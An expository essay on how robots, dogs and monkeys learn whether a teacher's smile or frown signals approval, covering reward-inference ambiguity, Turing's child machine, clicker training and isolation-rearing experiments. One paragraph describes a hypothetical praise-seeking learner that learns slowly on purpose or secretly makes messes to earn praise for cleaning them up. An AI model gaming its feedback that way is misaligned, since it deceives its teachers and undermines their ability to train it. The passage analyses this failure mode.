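# Learning to read a teacher's gestures and expressions as reward, and whether the sign of reward must be built in

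## What has to be learned before a smile can teach

Teachers let learners know how they are doing with signals such as a smile, a frown, a nod, a sharp tone or the word "good". Dogs, infants, and some robots and computer programs change their behaviour in response. Psychologists, animal trainers and computer scientists have all asked how a learner comes to treat such a signal as a judgement of its own behaviour, and how it could find out which signals mean approval if nobody has told it. Anyone who builds an artificial learner also has to decide how much of this knowledge to build in.

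Suppose a household robot is learning where cups go. Its teacher smiles when it puts a cup on the shelf and frowns when it puts one on the floor. The robot could conclude that cups belong on the shelf and that this teacher smiles when she approves. The same events also fit the conclusion that cups belong on the floor and that she smiles when she disapproves.

The floor lesson looks perverse only to somebody who already knows what smiles are. Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, a survey of machines that try to work out what a person wants from them, suggests setting that knowledge aside by imagining that we have to guess the wishes of a completely alien mind from recordings of its brain activity. If one squiggle in those recordings replaces the smile and another replaces the frown, neither lesson looks more natural than the other.

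Seeing the teacher react to more cups does not tell the robot whether a smile means approval or disapproval. Let r(a) be the teacher's evaluation of action a, either +1 or −1, and let f be her habit of expression, the rule that turns an evaluation into a face. The robot sees only the face, f(r(a)). Suppose we reverse every evaluation, so that r′(a) = −r(a), and also reverse the habit, so that f′(x) = f(−x). Then f′(r′(a)) = f(r(a)) for every action, so both accounts predict the same faces, and no number of cups changes the odds between them. We call the account with both reversed the *reversed reading*. Something other than the faces has to rule it out.

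*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether a learner that prefers simpler explanations would reject the reversed reading as contrived. It does so for a related problem, inferring what a person wants from what she does. The paper describes a person as a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour more or less rationally. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). If the negative planner −p is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R). A person who competently pursues what she wants therefore behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it.

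Simplicity barely separates the two, because the reversed pair adds little more than a couple of minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and they argue that this length is about the same for the true pair and the reversed one. (They call this result semi-formal; program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language to favour either pair.) They also assume that the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so more observation would not help. They conclude that the observer needs an assumption about wants or planning that observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

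The same algebra applies to smiles if the teacher's habit of expression takes the place of the planner. But it describes a learner that can only observe somebody else, whereas a puppy can also learn from its own meals and bruises.

### Reward, policy and cue

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error. At each step an agent perceives a *state* (its situation, so far as it can sense it), takes an action, and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Learning changes the policy to increase the total reward over time. The *value* of a state is a prediction of the reward the agent will receive from there on. A state that brings no reward itself can have a high value because reward regularly follows it.

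In the standard set-up, the agent receives reward as a signed number. It doesn't have to learn that +1 is better than −1, because the algorithm already works to increase that number.

The agent perceives a smile as a pattern of pixels, with no numerical reward attached. A *cue* is anything a teacher does that the learner can perceive. The *sign of reward* is whether a cue counts for or against the behaviour it follows. The cue expresses the teacher's actual evaluation, the *latent reward*, which the learner never observes directly.

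Cederborg sketches how a learner might work with a reward it cannot observe. The learner starts with prior beliefs about how its actions affect the hidden reward and how the hidden reward affects what it can observe, then updates both. It can also test rival hypotheses by choosing actions for which they predict different observations. The robot with the cups has no such action. The straight and reversed readings predict the same expression whatever it does, so only its prior beliefs can favor one reading over the other.

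### Four separate problems

A learner that starts with no knowledge of smiles must do four things before a smile can teach it anything. It must detect the smile, discover that the smile evaluates its own behaviour, work out whether that evaluation is positive or negative, and be motivated by it. Success at one of these does not ensure success at the others.

Detection is the most familiar engineering problem. According to Cederborg, it was hard in 2017 because lighting changed and people tended to move their heads as their mood shifted. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent that learned a task from its trainers' facial expressions alone, though its performance was modest. The agent also had help, since the trainers were concentrating on the training, some had been told to make faces deliberately, and the system made its predictions from faces at the moments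 when trainers were also pressing keys to give feedback.

Those keypresses identified which facial expressions to count as responses to the agent. Without them, a learner has to work this out for itself, since the teacher may be smiling at a text message or frowning at a spider beside the cup. The learner can at least test whether her expression depends on its actions. If she smiles after 80 per cent of shelf placements and 20 per cent of floor placements, the smile has something to do with where the cup went. But this doesn't establish that she is evaluating the placement, since a refrigerator light also depends on what the robot does to the door. Even a perfect test of dependence wouldn't determine whether a smile is positive or negative reward, because swapping "smile" and "frown" throughout the records would leave the dependence equally strong.

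Silence is also hard to interpret. A teacher who stops giving feedback may be satisfied, as Cederborg points out, but she may just as well have given up on the learner, grown bored, or become distracted.

The sign of an expression can only be positive or negative, but it can still be hard to learn because people smile for different reasons. Cederborg raises the possibility that one teacher's polite smile means "right action, bad outcome" while her spontaneous smile means that both were good. A teacher may also smile in sympathy, to console a learner who has failed. A learner whose detector lumps these smiles together will find that "smile" follows both success and failure, and it can't learn the sign because the category doesn't have a single one. So although the problems are distinct, a poor solution to one can prevent the learner from solving another.

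### Knowing that she disapproves

Suppose the robot has solved all of this and correctly infers that the teacher disapproves of cups on the floor. Its reward, however, is the number of cups it puts down per hour, and the floor is closer than the shelf. Her disapproval is then just another fact it can use, like the height of the shelf. It can predict that she will probably come over to pick up the cup, and leave her room, but nothing in the robot makes her disapproval count against using the floor, and reading her face better would only give it more detail about that disapproval.

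*Alienation and meta-ethics* imagines a human version of the case, in which people completely understand an airtight proof that they ought to eat a brick but cannot get themselves to want to. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* applies this distinction between understanding and motivation to current AI models, whose initial training on a vast amount of human writing plausibly gives them an early grasp of what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean. The essay treats that grasp as relevant to how such models turn out, but grants that one can know what the words mean without being motivated by them.

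Changing what a rat needs can reverse its response to a taste, even when the rat has learned nothing new about what the taste predicts. Rats with enough sodium avoid strong salt. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes experiments in which rats first met a sour or bitter taste mixed with salt. When the rats were later short of sodium, they sought out and drank the sour or bitter liquid on its own, although they had never tasted salt in that state. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reports the same kind of reversal for salt itself, again in animals that had never been deprived of sodium before.

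*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the general idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that a learned cue motivates an animal only in combination with its current bodily state. Salt is a bodily need, and the experiments do not show whether anything comparable underlies a wish for approval.

A learner that responds to smiles can try to get them, or it can try to do what they indicate the teacher wants. Cederborg builds his survey on this distinction. He points out that if a teacher gives more praise than criticism during training and stops once the learner is competent, a learner that seeks praise does best by learning slowly. It could also make a mess in secret and collect praise for cleaning it up. Human teachers do give feedback that can be exploited this way. In one experiment that Cederborg describes, an agent moved to a bad location and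 then returned to where it had started, and people tended to give it more positive than negative feedback over the whole loop. An agent that added up the feedback would have had every reason to repeat the loop, even though it had the sign of the feedback right.

A learner that reads the teacher correctly and wants to annoy her will put the cups on the floor, and so will a learner that wants to please her but has the sign reversed. Nobody could tell the two apart from where they put the cups. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, this time with the teacher as the observer.

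### Three things "hard-wired" can mean

Saying that a smile's meaning is hard-wired can amount to quite different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The simplest possibility is that *the cue itself has a built-in sign*. Seeing a smile raises the learner's reward before it has any experience of what follows smiles. A programmer can do this with a line of code that adds one to the reward whenever a smile detector fires. An animal would have to inherit the response, and should then show it the first time it sees a smile.

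Alternatively, *the cue takes its sign from a built-in reward*, such as food. The smile starts out neutral, and the learner comes to value it because of what follows it, as when a dog trainer pairs a click with food. Suppose food has a value of +1, the smile starts at 0, and each pairing moves the smile's value a tenth of the way towards the value of what follows. The smile's value is 0.1 after one pairing, 0.19 after two and 0.271 after three. If a painful shock with a value of −1 followed the smile instead, the smile's value after three pairings would be −0.271. The learner links the smile to the outcome through experience, but the sign comes entirely from the outcome, so a dog whose owners smiled before every scolding would learn to dread smiles.

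The remaining possibility is that *the learner infers the sign from built-in assumptions*. Neither the smile nor anything paired with it needs to feel good. Suppose a robot assumes that when it copies something its teacher does, she will approve with probability 0.9. It watches her put a cup on the shelf, copies her, and sees a smile. The smile had a probability of 0.9 if smiles mean approval and 0.1 if they mean disapproval. If the robot began with even odds, the odds that smiles mean approval are now nine to one, and a second, independent example like this would raise them to eighty-one to one.

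Assuming that the teacher wants to be copied lets the robot tell the correct reading of her expressions from the reversed one, which it could not do from any number of expressions alone. But the assumption can be false. In Cederborg's example, a teacher who eats candy in front of the television may not want the learner to do the same. If she frowned when the robot copied her bad habits, it would grow steadily more confident in the reversed reading, in which a frown means approval. Researchers have since worked out formally which assumptions are enough to rule out that reading, in a framework they call interaction-grounded learning.

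### Turing's child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made an early proposal to teach a machine by approval and disapproval. He thought writing a program that imitates an adult mind would take some sixty programmers decades, so he suggested writing one that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and plenty of blank sheets.

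Part of the machine's education would consist of punishments and rewards. The machine would be built so that events shortly before a punishment signal became unlikely to recur, while those leading up to a reward signal became more likely to. Turing added that this did not assume the machine had feelings. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

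*On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 1996) identifies that machine as a design from a 1948 report by Turing. The machine had two input lines, one for pleasure and one for pain, and a table that listed, for each internal state, an action to perform and a symbol, 0 or 1, that determined the next state. At first, many of the symbols were missing. When the machine reached a gap, it entered 0 or 1 at random as a tentative choice. A pulse on the pleasure line made all tentative entries permanent, and a pulse on the pain line erased them.

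In this machine, "pleasure" is only the name of the input line that makes entries permanent. If the trainer had confused the two plugs, the machine would have erased everything she liked and kept what she disliked, and it could not have detected the mistake. Turing's design assumed that reward arrives on an input whose effect the builder has already fixed. Because of this wiring, the child machine doesn't have to detect a smile, work out that the smile concerns its behaviour, learn whether it is positive or negative, or have a reason to care. A later implementation, *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, still needed an explicit definition of pain for each kind of body the program controlled, and of pleasure as a reduction in that body's drives.

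Turing recognized that two such lines can carry little information. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a long poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. So Turing wanted additional, "unemotional" channels for giving the machine orders in some language, and the machine would learn to obey those orders through reward and punishment.

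Turing also considered a machine with a complete system of logic built in. In his example, the teacher says "Do your homework now". The machine records that she said so, combines this with the stored proposition that everything the teacher says is true, and concludes that the order itself is an established fact. That conclusion alone does not make the machine do the homework, so Turing added a rule that the machine automatically carries out an order as soon as it classes the order as well established. He attributed this step to "the construction of the machine".

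## Dogs, clickers and praise

Turing had to wire up his machine's pleasure line himself, but a dog is born with something similar. Food strengthens whatever the dog did just before eating, without any training, and psychologists call it a *primary reinforcer*. Trainers can use food to give value to a cue that starts out with none. Many use the sharp sound of a clicker, a small hand-held device.

Suppose a trainer wants a dog to open a bread box by pushing up the handle with its nose. She first clicks and gives the dog a piece of sausage, repeatedly, until it expects food whenever it hears the click. Then she clicks when the dog turns towards the box. Once it does that reliably, she clicks only when it touches the box, then only when its nose is under the handle, and finally only when the lid is all the way up. Food still follows every click. Rewarding successive steps towards the desired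 behaviour is called *shaping*. Dogs hardly ever open bread boxes with their noses by chance, so a trainer who waited for the finished behaviour might never get to reward it.

The click also helps with timing, since the trainer can press a button faster than she can deliver sausage. Even short delays can slow learning badly. *How clicker training works* (Feng, Howell and Bennett, 2016) describes a 1948 experiment in which rats learned to tell black from white. The median number of trials they needed was 20 when food came immediately, 580 when it came after five seconds, and 155 when it came after five seconds but an immediate signal showed that it was coming.

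### How the click gets its value

In the earlier example, each pairing moved a smile's value a tenth of the way towards the value of what followed. That calculation used a standard learning rule:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the click's current value to the dog, r is the value of whatever follows the click, and α is the fraction of the gap between V and r that the dog closes with each pairing. If food has a value of 1 and α is 0.2, a click that starts at 0 rises to 0.2 after one pairing, 0.36 after two and 0.488 after three. After n pairings its value is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or about 0.89 after ten. The click is now a *conditioned reinforcer*, a formerly neutral cue that strengthens behaviour because of what it has been paired with.

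If a shock worth −1 follows the click instead, the click is worth about −0.89 after ten pairings. For any r, the click's value after n pairings is r(1 − 0.8ⁿ). The part in brackets is always positive, so the click's value has the same sign as r. The formula doesn't include any property of the sound itself.

The dog therefore doesn't face the robot's problem with the cups, because it could take the click as a bad sign only if it disliked sausage.

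If the food stops, r is 0, and the click loses a fifth of its remaining value each time it sounds. Its value falls from 0.89 to 0.71, then to 0.57, and is about 0.10 after ten clicks without food. Psychologists call this *extinction*, and they use the same word for the fading of a behaviour that is no longer rewarded.

Clicker training draws on the learning theory of B. F. Skinner, who showed with four rats in the 1930s that a sound can become rewarding when it is paired with food and lose that effect when the food stops. He played the rats a sound together with food 60 times, then gave them a lever that produced the sound but never any food. According to Feng and colleagues, the rats pressed it at a high rate at first but had almost stopped within 30 to 50 trials. In a later experiment, horses pushed a flap more often for a sound previously paired with food than for a neutral one, but the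 difference lasted only half an hour.

Real animals don't follow the formula exactly. When food stops, an animal typically responds more for a short time before it gives up, a burst the rule doesn't produce. The speed of learning also depends on the reward. Skinner reported that a hungry rat learned from one pairing that a sound predicted food, but needed twenty pairings when the reward was flavoured water. However, the term r − V, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, has a fairly close counterpart in the brain. Feng and colleagues explain that dopamine (a chemical messenger involved in motivation) rises when a trained animal notices the signal, doesn't rise again when the expected food arrives, and drops below its usual level if the food fails to come.

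### Rewarding, marking and bridging

Trainers often use "reinforcer", "marker" and "bridge" interchangeably for the click, but the words imply different mechanisms. A marker doesn't need a sign, because it only draws the dog's attention to what it was doing at that moment, and the food that comes later makes the behaviour worth repeating. A bridge fills the wait so that the dog can connect its action with the food. Only a reinforcer has a positive value of its own.

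Some experiments suggest that a signal can help an animal learn even when it doesn't indicate that a reward is coming. In 1983 Thomas and colleagues gave rats a sound, a light or a brief handling as they chose an arm of a T-shaped maze, whether they had chosen correctly or not. These rats learned in fewer trials than rats that got no signal. But when Williams compared similar groups in 1991, rats that heard a signal after every choice did no better than rats that heard none, and rats that heard it only after correct choices learned fastest. Feng and colleagues caution that the two experiments may have differed in how noticeable the signal was.

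*Function matters*, a later review, describes a test with pigeons. After a correct peck, a light of one colour came on immediately, and a light of another colour came on just before food arrived a minute later. After an incorrect peck, the order of the colours was reversed and no food came. The colour that came just before food therefore also came immediately after every mistake. If a cue paired with food rewards whatever it follows, that colour should have rewarded the mistakes. The review presents the experiment as evidence that a light's closeness in time to food influenced the birds more than its closeness to their choice.

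The evidence for bridging comes from pigeons too. They pecked harder at a light when a long sound filled the gap before food than when a short one did, even though both sounds had preceded food equally often. But a longer sound might simply be a stronger reward. Feng and colleagues conclude that clickers probably act as conditioned reinforcers, and may also mark and bridge.

None of this establishes its supporters' claim that clicker training is faster than training with food alone. Of the five comparisons that Feng and colleagues found, only one, with dwarf goats, showed faster learning with a signal. Chiandetti, Avella and colleagues (2016), in *Can clicker training facilitate conditioning in dogs?*, then tried the bread-box task on 51 pet dogs. Seventeen heard a click before their food, 17 heard the word "Bravo" and 17 just got the food. All learned to open the box, and the groups didn't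 differ significantly in the time or the number of attempts they needed. They also did about equally well with unfamiliar boxes. On the hardest one, 14 clicker dogs succeeded, compared with 15 in each of the other groups.

This is weak evidence against the click having value. With 17 dogs in each group, a modest benefit could easily go undetected. The trainer also bowed as she moved to put the food down, and Chiandetti and colleagues suspect that the bow worked as a conditioned reinforcer for the food-only dogs. If so, the experiment compared a click, a word and a gesture, and no group received food without a signal. A click also has little delay to bridge when food arrives almost immediately.

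Extinction ought to be a better test, because it removes the food. Smith and Davis (2008) found that clicker-trained dogs kept performing the trained behaviour for longer than other dogs once the food had stopped, though they hadn't learned it any faster. But the clicker dogs still heard clicks during this phase, while the others heard nothing. The result suggests that the click could sustain a behaviour for a while, as a conditioned reinforcer should, but it doesn't show that the clicker had taught the behaviour more thoroughly.

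A voice may be harder to use than a click because the animal has heard it before. In *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities*, an experiment on miniature pigs, the click outperformed a human voice. The piglets had been used to people since their first week, though they had heard far less human speech than pet dogs have, and the researchers suspect that the voice already meant something to them.

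### Does praise work without pairing?

The word "Bravo" worked as well as the click in the bread-box experiment, but the trainers had paired it with food and said it in a flat voice. The experiment therefore did not test whether dogs value warm praise that nobody has deliberately paired with anything.

Feuerbacher and Wynne (2015), in *Shut up and pet me!*, let dogs choose between praise and petting. In the set-up described by Maxwell (2015) in *Research Review*, two people sat in chairs. One petted the dog whenever it came close, and the other only talked to it, saying things like "What a sweet dog you are!" After five minutes they swapped roles for another five. The experimenters measured how long the dog stayed near each person. Shelter dogs and pet dogs all preferred petting, and pet dogs chose a stranger who petted them over their own owner who praised them. When the roles changed, the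 dogs moved to the person now petting.

In a second experiment, only one person was in the room, so choosing praise didn't mean giving up petting. Over eight three-minute sessions, dogs stayed no closer to a person who praised them than to one who ignored them. They showed no sign of tiring of petting. Vetstreet's *Study Finds Dogs Prefer Petting to Praise* reports 42 dogs in the first experiment and 72 in the second. Feuerbacher and Wynne conclude that praise probably has to be specifically conditioned before dogs will value it.

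That is a reasonable reading, and the experiments are hard to reconcile with a strong built-in liking for praise. But they can't show that praise means nothing to a dog that has never met people. An owner who repeatedly says "good dog" without giving the dog anything afterward is unintentionally running an extinction procedure, and the experiments can't distinguish praise that has lost its value this way from praise that never had any. The people in the experiment also didn't praise the dogs for any particular behavior. Hearing "good dog" immediately after sitting on command might affect a dog differently from hearing it while just standing there.

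If petting is a primary reinforcer, as Feuerbacher and Wynne think it may be, it could supply the sign for praise, because people often praise a dog while stroking it. Here too the dogs' histories make this hard to establish, since a dog may have learned to like being stroked by people who also feed it. Petting is also a weaker reward than food in most tests. *Dogs and wolves differ in their response allocation* recounts an experiment in which most pet dogs chose a person offering food over one offering petting, while shelter dogs readily switched to petting when food became a little scarcer. The pet dogs had gone without food for at least an hour but without their owners for ten minutes at most, so the comparison favored food. As with the rats and the salt, what an animal lacks affects how much it values a reward.

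In *‘Who’s a good boy?!’*, 33 dogs looked longer towards a person speaking in the exaggerated way people talk to pets than towards one using ordinary adult speech. Looking longer doesn't show that a dog will work for a person's approval, and a dog might attend to that tone of voice because it often comes before food.

### Praise in the scanner

Researchers can use brain scans to look for reward without asking the dog to do anything. Andics and colleagues (2016), in *Neural mechanisms for lexical processing in dogs*, played recordings of a trainer's voice to dogs that had learned to lie still in a scanner (13 dogs, according to the British Psychological Society's *Brain scan study reveals dogs attend to word meaning, not just intonation*). The recordings combined Hungarian praise words or neutral words, such as conjunctions, with a praising or neutral tone. If a praising tone were rewarding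 by itself, the brain's reward areas should have responded to it even when the words were neutral.

The reward areas responded most strongly to praise words in a praising tone, and the researchers found no separate effect of word or tone. They also checked which recording produced the largest response at each point in these areas. In the ventral striatum, a region that takes part in evaluating rewards, praise words in a praising tone produced the largest response at 71.3 per cent of the points, and neutral words in the same tone did so at 8.6 per cent. In the midbrain areas that contain dopamine neurons, the figures were 96.0 per cent and zero.

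Dogs aren't born knowing Hungarian, so part of this response has to be learned. Pairing would explain the whole pattern rather well, because people who praise their dogs normally use praise words and a praising tone together, and that combination would have come before treats and petting, particularly in the voice of the dogs' own trainer. Pairing can produce a response of this kind to a human gesture. Berns, Brooks and Spivak (2012), in *Functional MRI in Awake Unrestrained Dogs*, taught two dogs one hand signal that meant food and another that meant none, and the caudate, part of the striatum, responded more to the signal for food.

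The experiment on praise compared approval with neutral speech but included no scolding, so it couldn't show how dogs tell approval from disapproval. It also didn't test whether the dogs would work to hear the praise again, so the response in a reward area of the brain is compatible with Feuerbacher and Wynne's finding that dogs wouldn't stay close to a person for praise alone.

### Smiles and angry faces

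Müller, Schmitt and colleagues (2015), in *Dogs Can Discriminate Emotional Expressions of Human Faces*, showed pet dogs 15 pairs of pictures, each with a happy face and an angry one. Some dogs saw only the upper halves of the faces and others only the lower halves. Some dogs earned a reward for choosing the happy face and others for choosing the angry face.

The dogs then did better than chance at choosing between pictures they hadn't trained on, including new people's faces and the half of the face they hadn't seen. A dog that had learned only to look for bared teeth would have done no better than chance on pictures showing only the eyes, so Müller and colleagues infer that the dogs drew on their memories of real faces.

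Dogs could learn to choose either expression, which shows that a reward can give an angry face a positive value, at least for pictures during training. But the dogs rewarded for choosing angry faces took longer to learn, as Müller and colleagues had expected if dogs already found angry faces unpleasant. This is the best evidence here that dogs come to training with a positive or negative value already attached to an expression. But pet dogs have had years to learn what tends to follow an angry face, so it isn't evidence that they are born with that value.

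Müller told Live Science that he thought a lifetime of living with people was the most likely explanation (republished in Scientific American, 2015). *The Processing of Human Emotional Faces by Pet and Lab Dogs* (Barber, Randi and colleagues, 2016) supports a role for experience. It tracked the eyes of pet and laboratory dogs as they looked at human faces showing four emotions, and found pronounced differences between the groups. However, eye movements don't show whether a dog takes a smile as a good sign. A scanning experiment, *Dog brain representations of human facial expressions*, found that happy faces produced a stronger response than neutral ones in an area reaching into the caudate, but all eight dogs were pets, so there were no lab dogs for comparison.

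Breeding is the other possible source. People have lived with dogs for at least 15,000 years, and may have favoured animals that responded to human expressions without much teaching. Wolves raised by people could help to separate the effects of breeding and experience, because they grow up around people but haven't been bred to live with them. Andics and colleagues cite work in which dogs were more receptive than wolves to human vocal signals, though an animal can be receptive to a voice without finding it rewarding. Müller's team hoped to repeat the face experiment with wolves, according to the University of Veterinary Medicine, Vienna's *Here's looking at you* (2015). Even a difference between hand-reared wolves and pet dogs might only mean that dogs learn about people faster. Researchers would need to control animals' contact with faces from birth to find out whether an expression is positive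 or negative to them before any learning.

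## Monkeys raised without seeing other monkeys

In the 1960s the psychologist Gene Sackett controlled infant rhesus monkeys' exposure to faces from birth. His 1966 paper, *Monkeys reared in isolation with pictures as visual input*, examined how infants that had never met another monkey reacted to a picture of one making a threat.

Rhesus monkeys have a small set of fixed facial signals. An open mouth with a hard stare is a threat, and bared teeth signal fear and submission. *The effects of 5-hydroxytryptophan on attention and central serotonin neurochemistry*, an experiment on how monkeys look at these faces, describes a third, friendly signal, in which the animal smacks its lips to calm things down. An infant growing up in a troop could learn that the stare comes before a bite, but Sackett's monkeys had never been bitten.

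### Sackett's experiment

Eight infant monkeys each lived alone in a closed cage from birth to nine months. Sackett projected colour slides onto a wall of the cage, and these were almost the only varied things the infants had to look at. Some slides showed monkeys threatening, cowering, playing, exploring or mating, or showed a mother with her infant or an infant alone. Others showed things other than monkeys, such as a living room, a sunset and geometric patterns.

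In some sessions the experimenter chose the slides and recorded what the infant did. In others the infant could turn pictures on by touching a lever. Lever touches are better evidence of the sign of reward than excitement is, because an animal can get excited about something it likes or something it dislikes. If the infant stops touching the lever when a touch would show one kind of picture, it probably doesn't want to see that kind.

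Pictures of infants and of threatening monkeys produced the most exploration, play, calling and signs of distress. The threat pictures caused little distress at first, but a great deal when the infants being tested were about 80 to 120 days old. During those weeks, the infants very rarely touched the lever to see the threat pictures. The distress then declined, although the pictures hadn't changed.

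Sackett concluded that a threatening face sets off an inborn fear that appears at a particular stage of development. The learning rule for the clicker helps show why this is plausible. Nothing good or bad followed the threat pictures, so pairing would have left their value at zero, and their negative value must have come from something other than pairing.

The later decline is harder to interpret. Animals often stop responding to something alarming that repeatedly proves harmless, which psychologists call *habituation*. If that happened here, the infants were born with a readiness to fear the face, and experience could weaken it. But the fear might have faded with age anyway. Sackett couldn't rule this out because he had no comparison group in which something unpleasant followed the threat pictures.

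### How much the pictures can prove

Eight animals is a small sample, though each saw the pictures many times over several months. The bigger worry is what isolation did to them. Dobson studied this problem in a 1978 thesis, *Reactions to conspecifics as novel stimuli*. He trained 16 young rhesus monkeys, some housed alone and some in groups of four, to press a bar for food. An unfamiliar monkey then appeared unexpectedly behind a clear partition. The results supported the idea that deprived monkeys are unusually fearful more than the idea that they are insensitive to social signals, but neither idea explained most of the animals' behavior.

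General fearfulness wouldn't explain why threat pictures upset Sackett's infants more than a sunset did, or why the effect was concentrated in six weeks. But it could have exaggerated a difference that would be slight in a normal infant. Rearing also affects how monkeys look at pictures in general. Wood, Mason and Kenney (1979), in *Contrasts in visual responsiveness and emotional arousal between rhesus monkeys*, found that monkeys raised with dogs looked at slides more often and for longer than monkeys raised with lifeless substitute mothers.

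Evidence from monkeys raised with more company gives some support to the age at which the fear appeared. Infants in less extreme laboratory conditions begin to adjust their defensive behaviour to a human intruder at around two to four months. However, *Early experience affects the strength of vigilance for threat* (Mandalaywala, Parker and Maestripieri, 2014) found no bias towards social threat in free-ranging infants at three months, but did find one at nine months. Its test measured attention rather than distress, so both results can be right. The strength of the bias depended on the infants' early experience, so even if the sign of a threatening face is inborn, the size of the reaction may not be.

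Another possibility is that the infants reacted to some simple feature of the slides. A threat face has what Scientific American (2002) calls an "open mouth and piercing stare", and perhaps two large eyes pointing at the viewer were enough. *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes*, a critical review, mentions birds that are innately disposed to flee from eye-like patterns, even ones that don't exactly match any particular predator's eyes.

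Even if eyes alone frightened the infants, the sign would still be built in. The infants would have inherited a dislike of being stared at rather than a concept of threat, which changes only the description of the cue. The objection would be much more serious if the threat slides differed from the others in something unrelated to faces, such as contrast or how close the animal was to the camera. Photographs of different scenes always differ in many ways, and eight monkeys' reactions to them can't isolate the feature that mattered.

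Experiments with warning calls avoid the problems of photographs. *Behavioral responses to species-specific warning calls in infant squirrel monkeys* describes six infants raised in social isolation. When the experimenters played squirrel monkeys' call for birds of prey, the infants promptly fled to their substitute mothers, much as infants with real mothers do. The call for predators on the ground had a weaker effect, and the infants soon got used to it. When the experimenters played this second call to two of the infants while showing them an object, both avoided the object and clung to the substitute mother, but they thoroughly explored an object paired with an ordinary tone.

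So a call the infants had apparently never heard from another monkey made them wary of something new. Two animals are too few to establish much, and isolation doesn't remove all relevant experience, since an isolated infant can still hear itself. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on newly hatched birds, reports that ducklings' preference for their species' calls depends on sounds they make before hatching.

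### Monkeys that had never seen a face

A later study, *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (Sugita, 2008), kept monkeys from seeing any faces, including faces in pictures, for 6 to 24 months. When the monkeys first saw photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces and could tell individual faces apart. Each monkey then saw only human or only monkey faces for a month. The monkeys soon became good at telling apart only the faces of the species they had seen, and had marked difficulty regaining the ability for the other species.

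A team at Harvard Medical School led by Margaret Livingstone got a different result in 2017. According to New Statesman, they raised three macaques with furry substitute mothers and soft toys in a curtained-off space where the animals could hear and smell other monkeys, and the keepers wore welders' masks. At about six months, ordinary macaques have *face patches*, brain areas that respond more to faces than to other things. Massive Science reports that the face-deprived monkeys had none, although their patches for hands and bodies were normal. They also lacked ordinary monkeys' preference for looking at faces.

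The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether a monkey needs to see faces before it takes an interest in them. In a review written before the Harvard experiment, McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher (2008) argued that human newborns and Sugita's monkeys can tell faces apart very early, but that experience then narrows the range of faces they distinguish well.

The Harvard result can be reconciled with Sackett's. An animal that can't process faces properly can hardly be afraid of an expression, but Sackett's infants had been looking at slides of monkey faces for weeks before the threat pictures frightened them. Those slides could have supplied whatever visual experience a developing brain needs to recognise a face. No attack ever came, however, so the infants couldn't have learned from the slides to fear one kind of face. It is therefore quite possible that monkeys learn to see faces but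 don't have to learn that a threatening one is bad.

The two later experiments measured interest in faces, discrimination and brain responses, but not whether an expression was pleasant or unpleasant to the monkeys. The obvious test would be to repeat Sackett's experiment with better pictures, but this is unlikely to happen. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* describes total isolation as one of several extreme and controversial methods from that period that ethical objections have most likely ruled out.

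### Learning from another monkey's fear

A threatening face is unpleasant for the monkey it is directed at, but a frightened face can be useful to a monkey that is only watching, because it can be a sign of danger nearby. Susan Mineka and Michael Cook studied this in a long series of experiments with monkeys and snakes.

Wild-reared rhesus monkeys are usually terrified of snakes, but laboratory-reared ones usually aren't. After a few sessions of watching a wild-reared monkey (the *model*) panic near a snake, most of the laboratory monkeys became intensely afraid of snakes too, even though no snake had hurt them. They were still afraid three months later. The more frightened the model was, the more fear the observer acquired.

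In these experiments the model's fear plays the same role as sausage in clicker training. The snake starts out neutral, the model's fear follows it, and the snake takes on a negative value. Mineka and Cook supported this interpretation in 1993. The observers' distress as they watched was closely correlated with the model's fear. All of them were upset during the first session, but only those that could see the snake stayed upset in later sessions, while the rest got used to the sight of a frightened monkey. Since one session was enough to produce a significant fear of snakes, those that could see the snake were probably reacting to the snake itself in later sessions.

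The model's fear loses its effect quickly, but a monkey watching can learn something from it first. Sackett's threat pictures may have lost their effect in a similar way, with no snake or bite to frighten the monkeys in their place.

Unlike Sackett's monkeys, these observers had grown up around other monkeys. The experimenters knew that the observers had no experience of snakes, but hadn't controlled what they might have learned about other monkeys' fear. An observer could have learned years earlier that when a cage-mate screams and clutches the bars, something bad is about to happen. So the experiments show that another animal's expression can give an object its sign, but they don't show whether the sign of the expression itself was learned or built in.

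### Snakes, flowers and edited videotape

*Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey. The test needed models (the monkeys being watched) that seemed equally frightened of a snake and of something harmless, such as flowers, which monkeys don't normally fear. The experimenters therefore filmed two models reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one, then edited the video so that the same reaction appeared to be to either a smaller toy snake or silk flowers. One of the models had itself learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey in an earlier experiment.

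Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys watched the tapes over 12 sessions. Each tape mixed half a dozen minute-long scenes of the model in terror with short scenes in which the model calmly reached over a wooden block for food. Some observers saw only the snake version and others only the flower version. They seemed to take the films as real. A few reached for the food on the screen, and they retreated and looked away when the model panicked.

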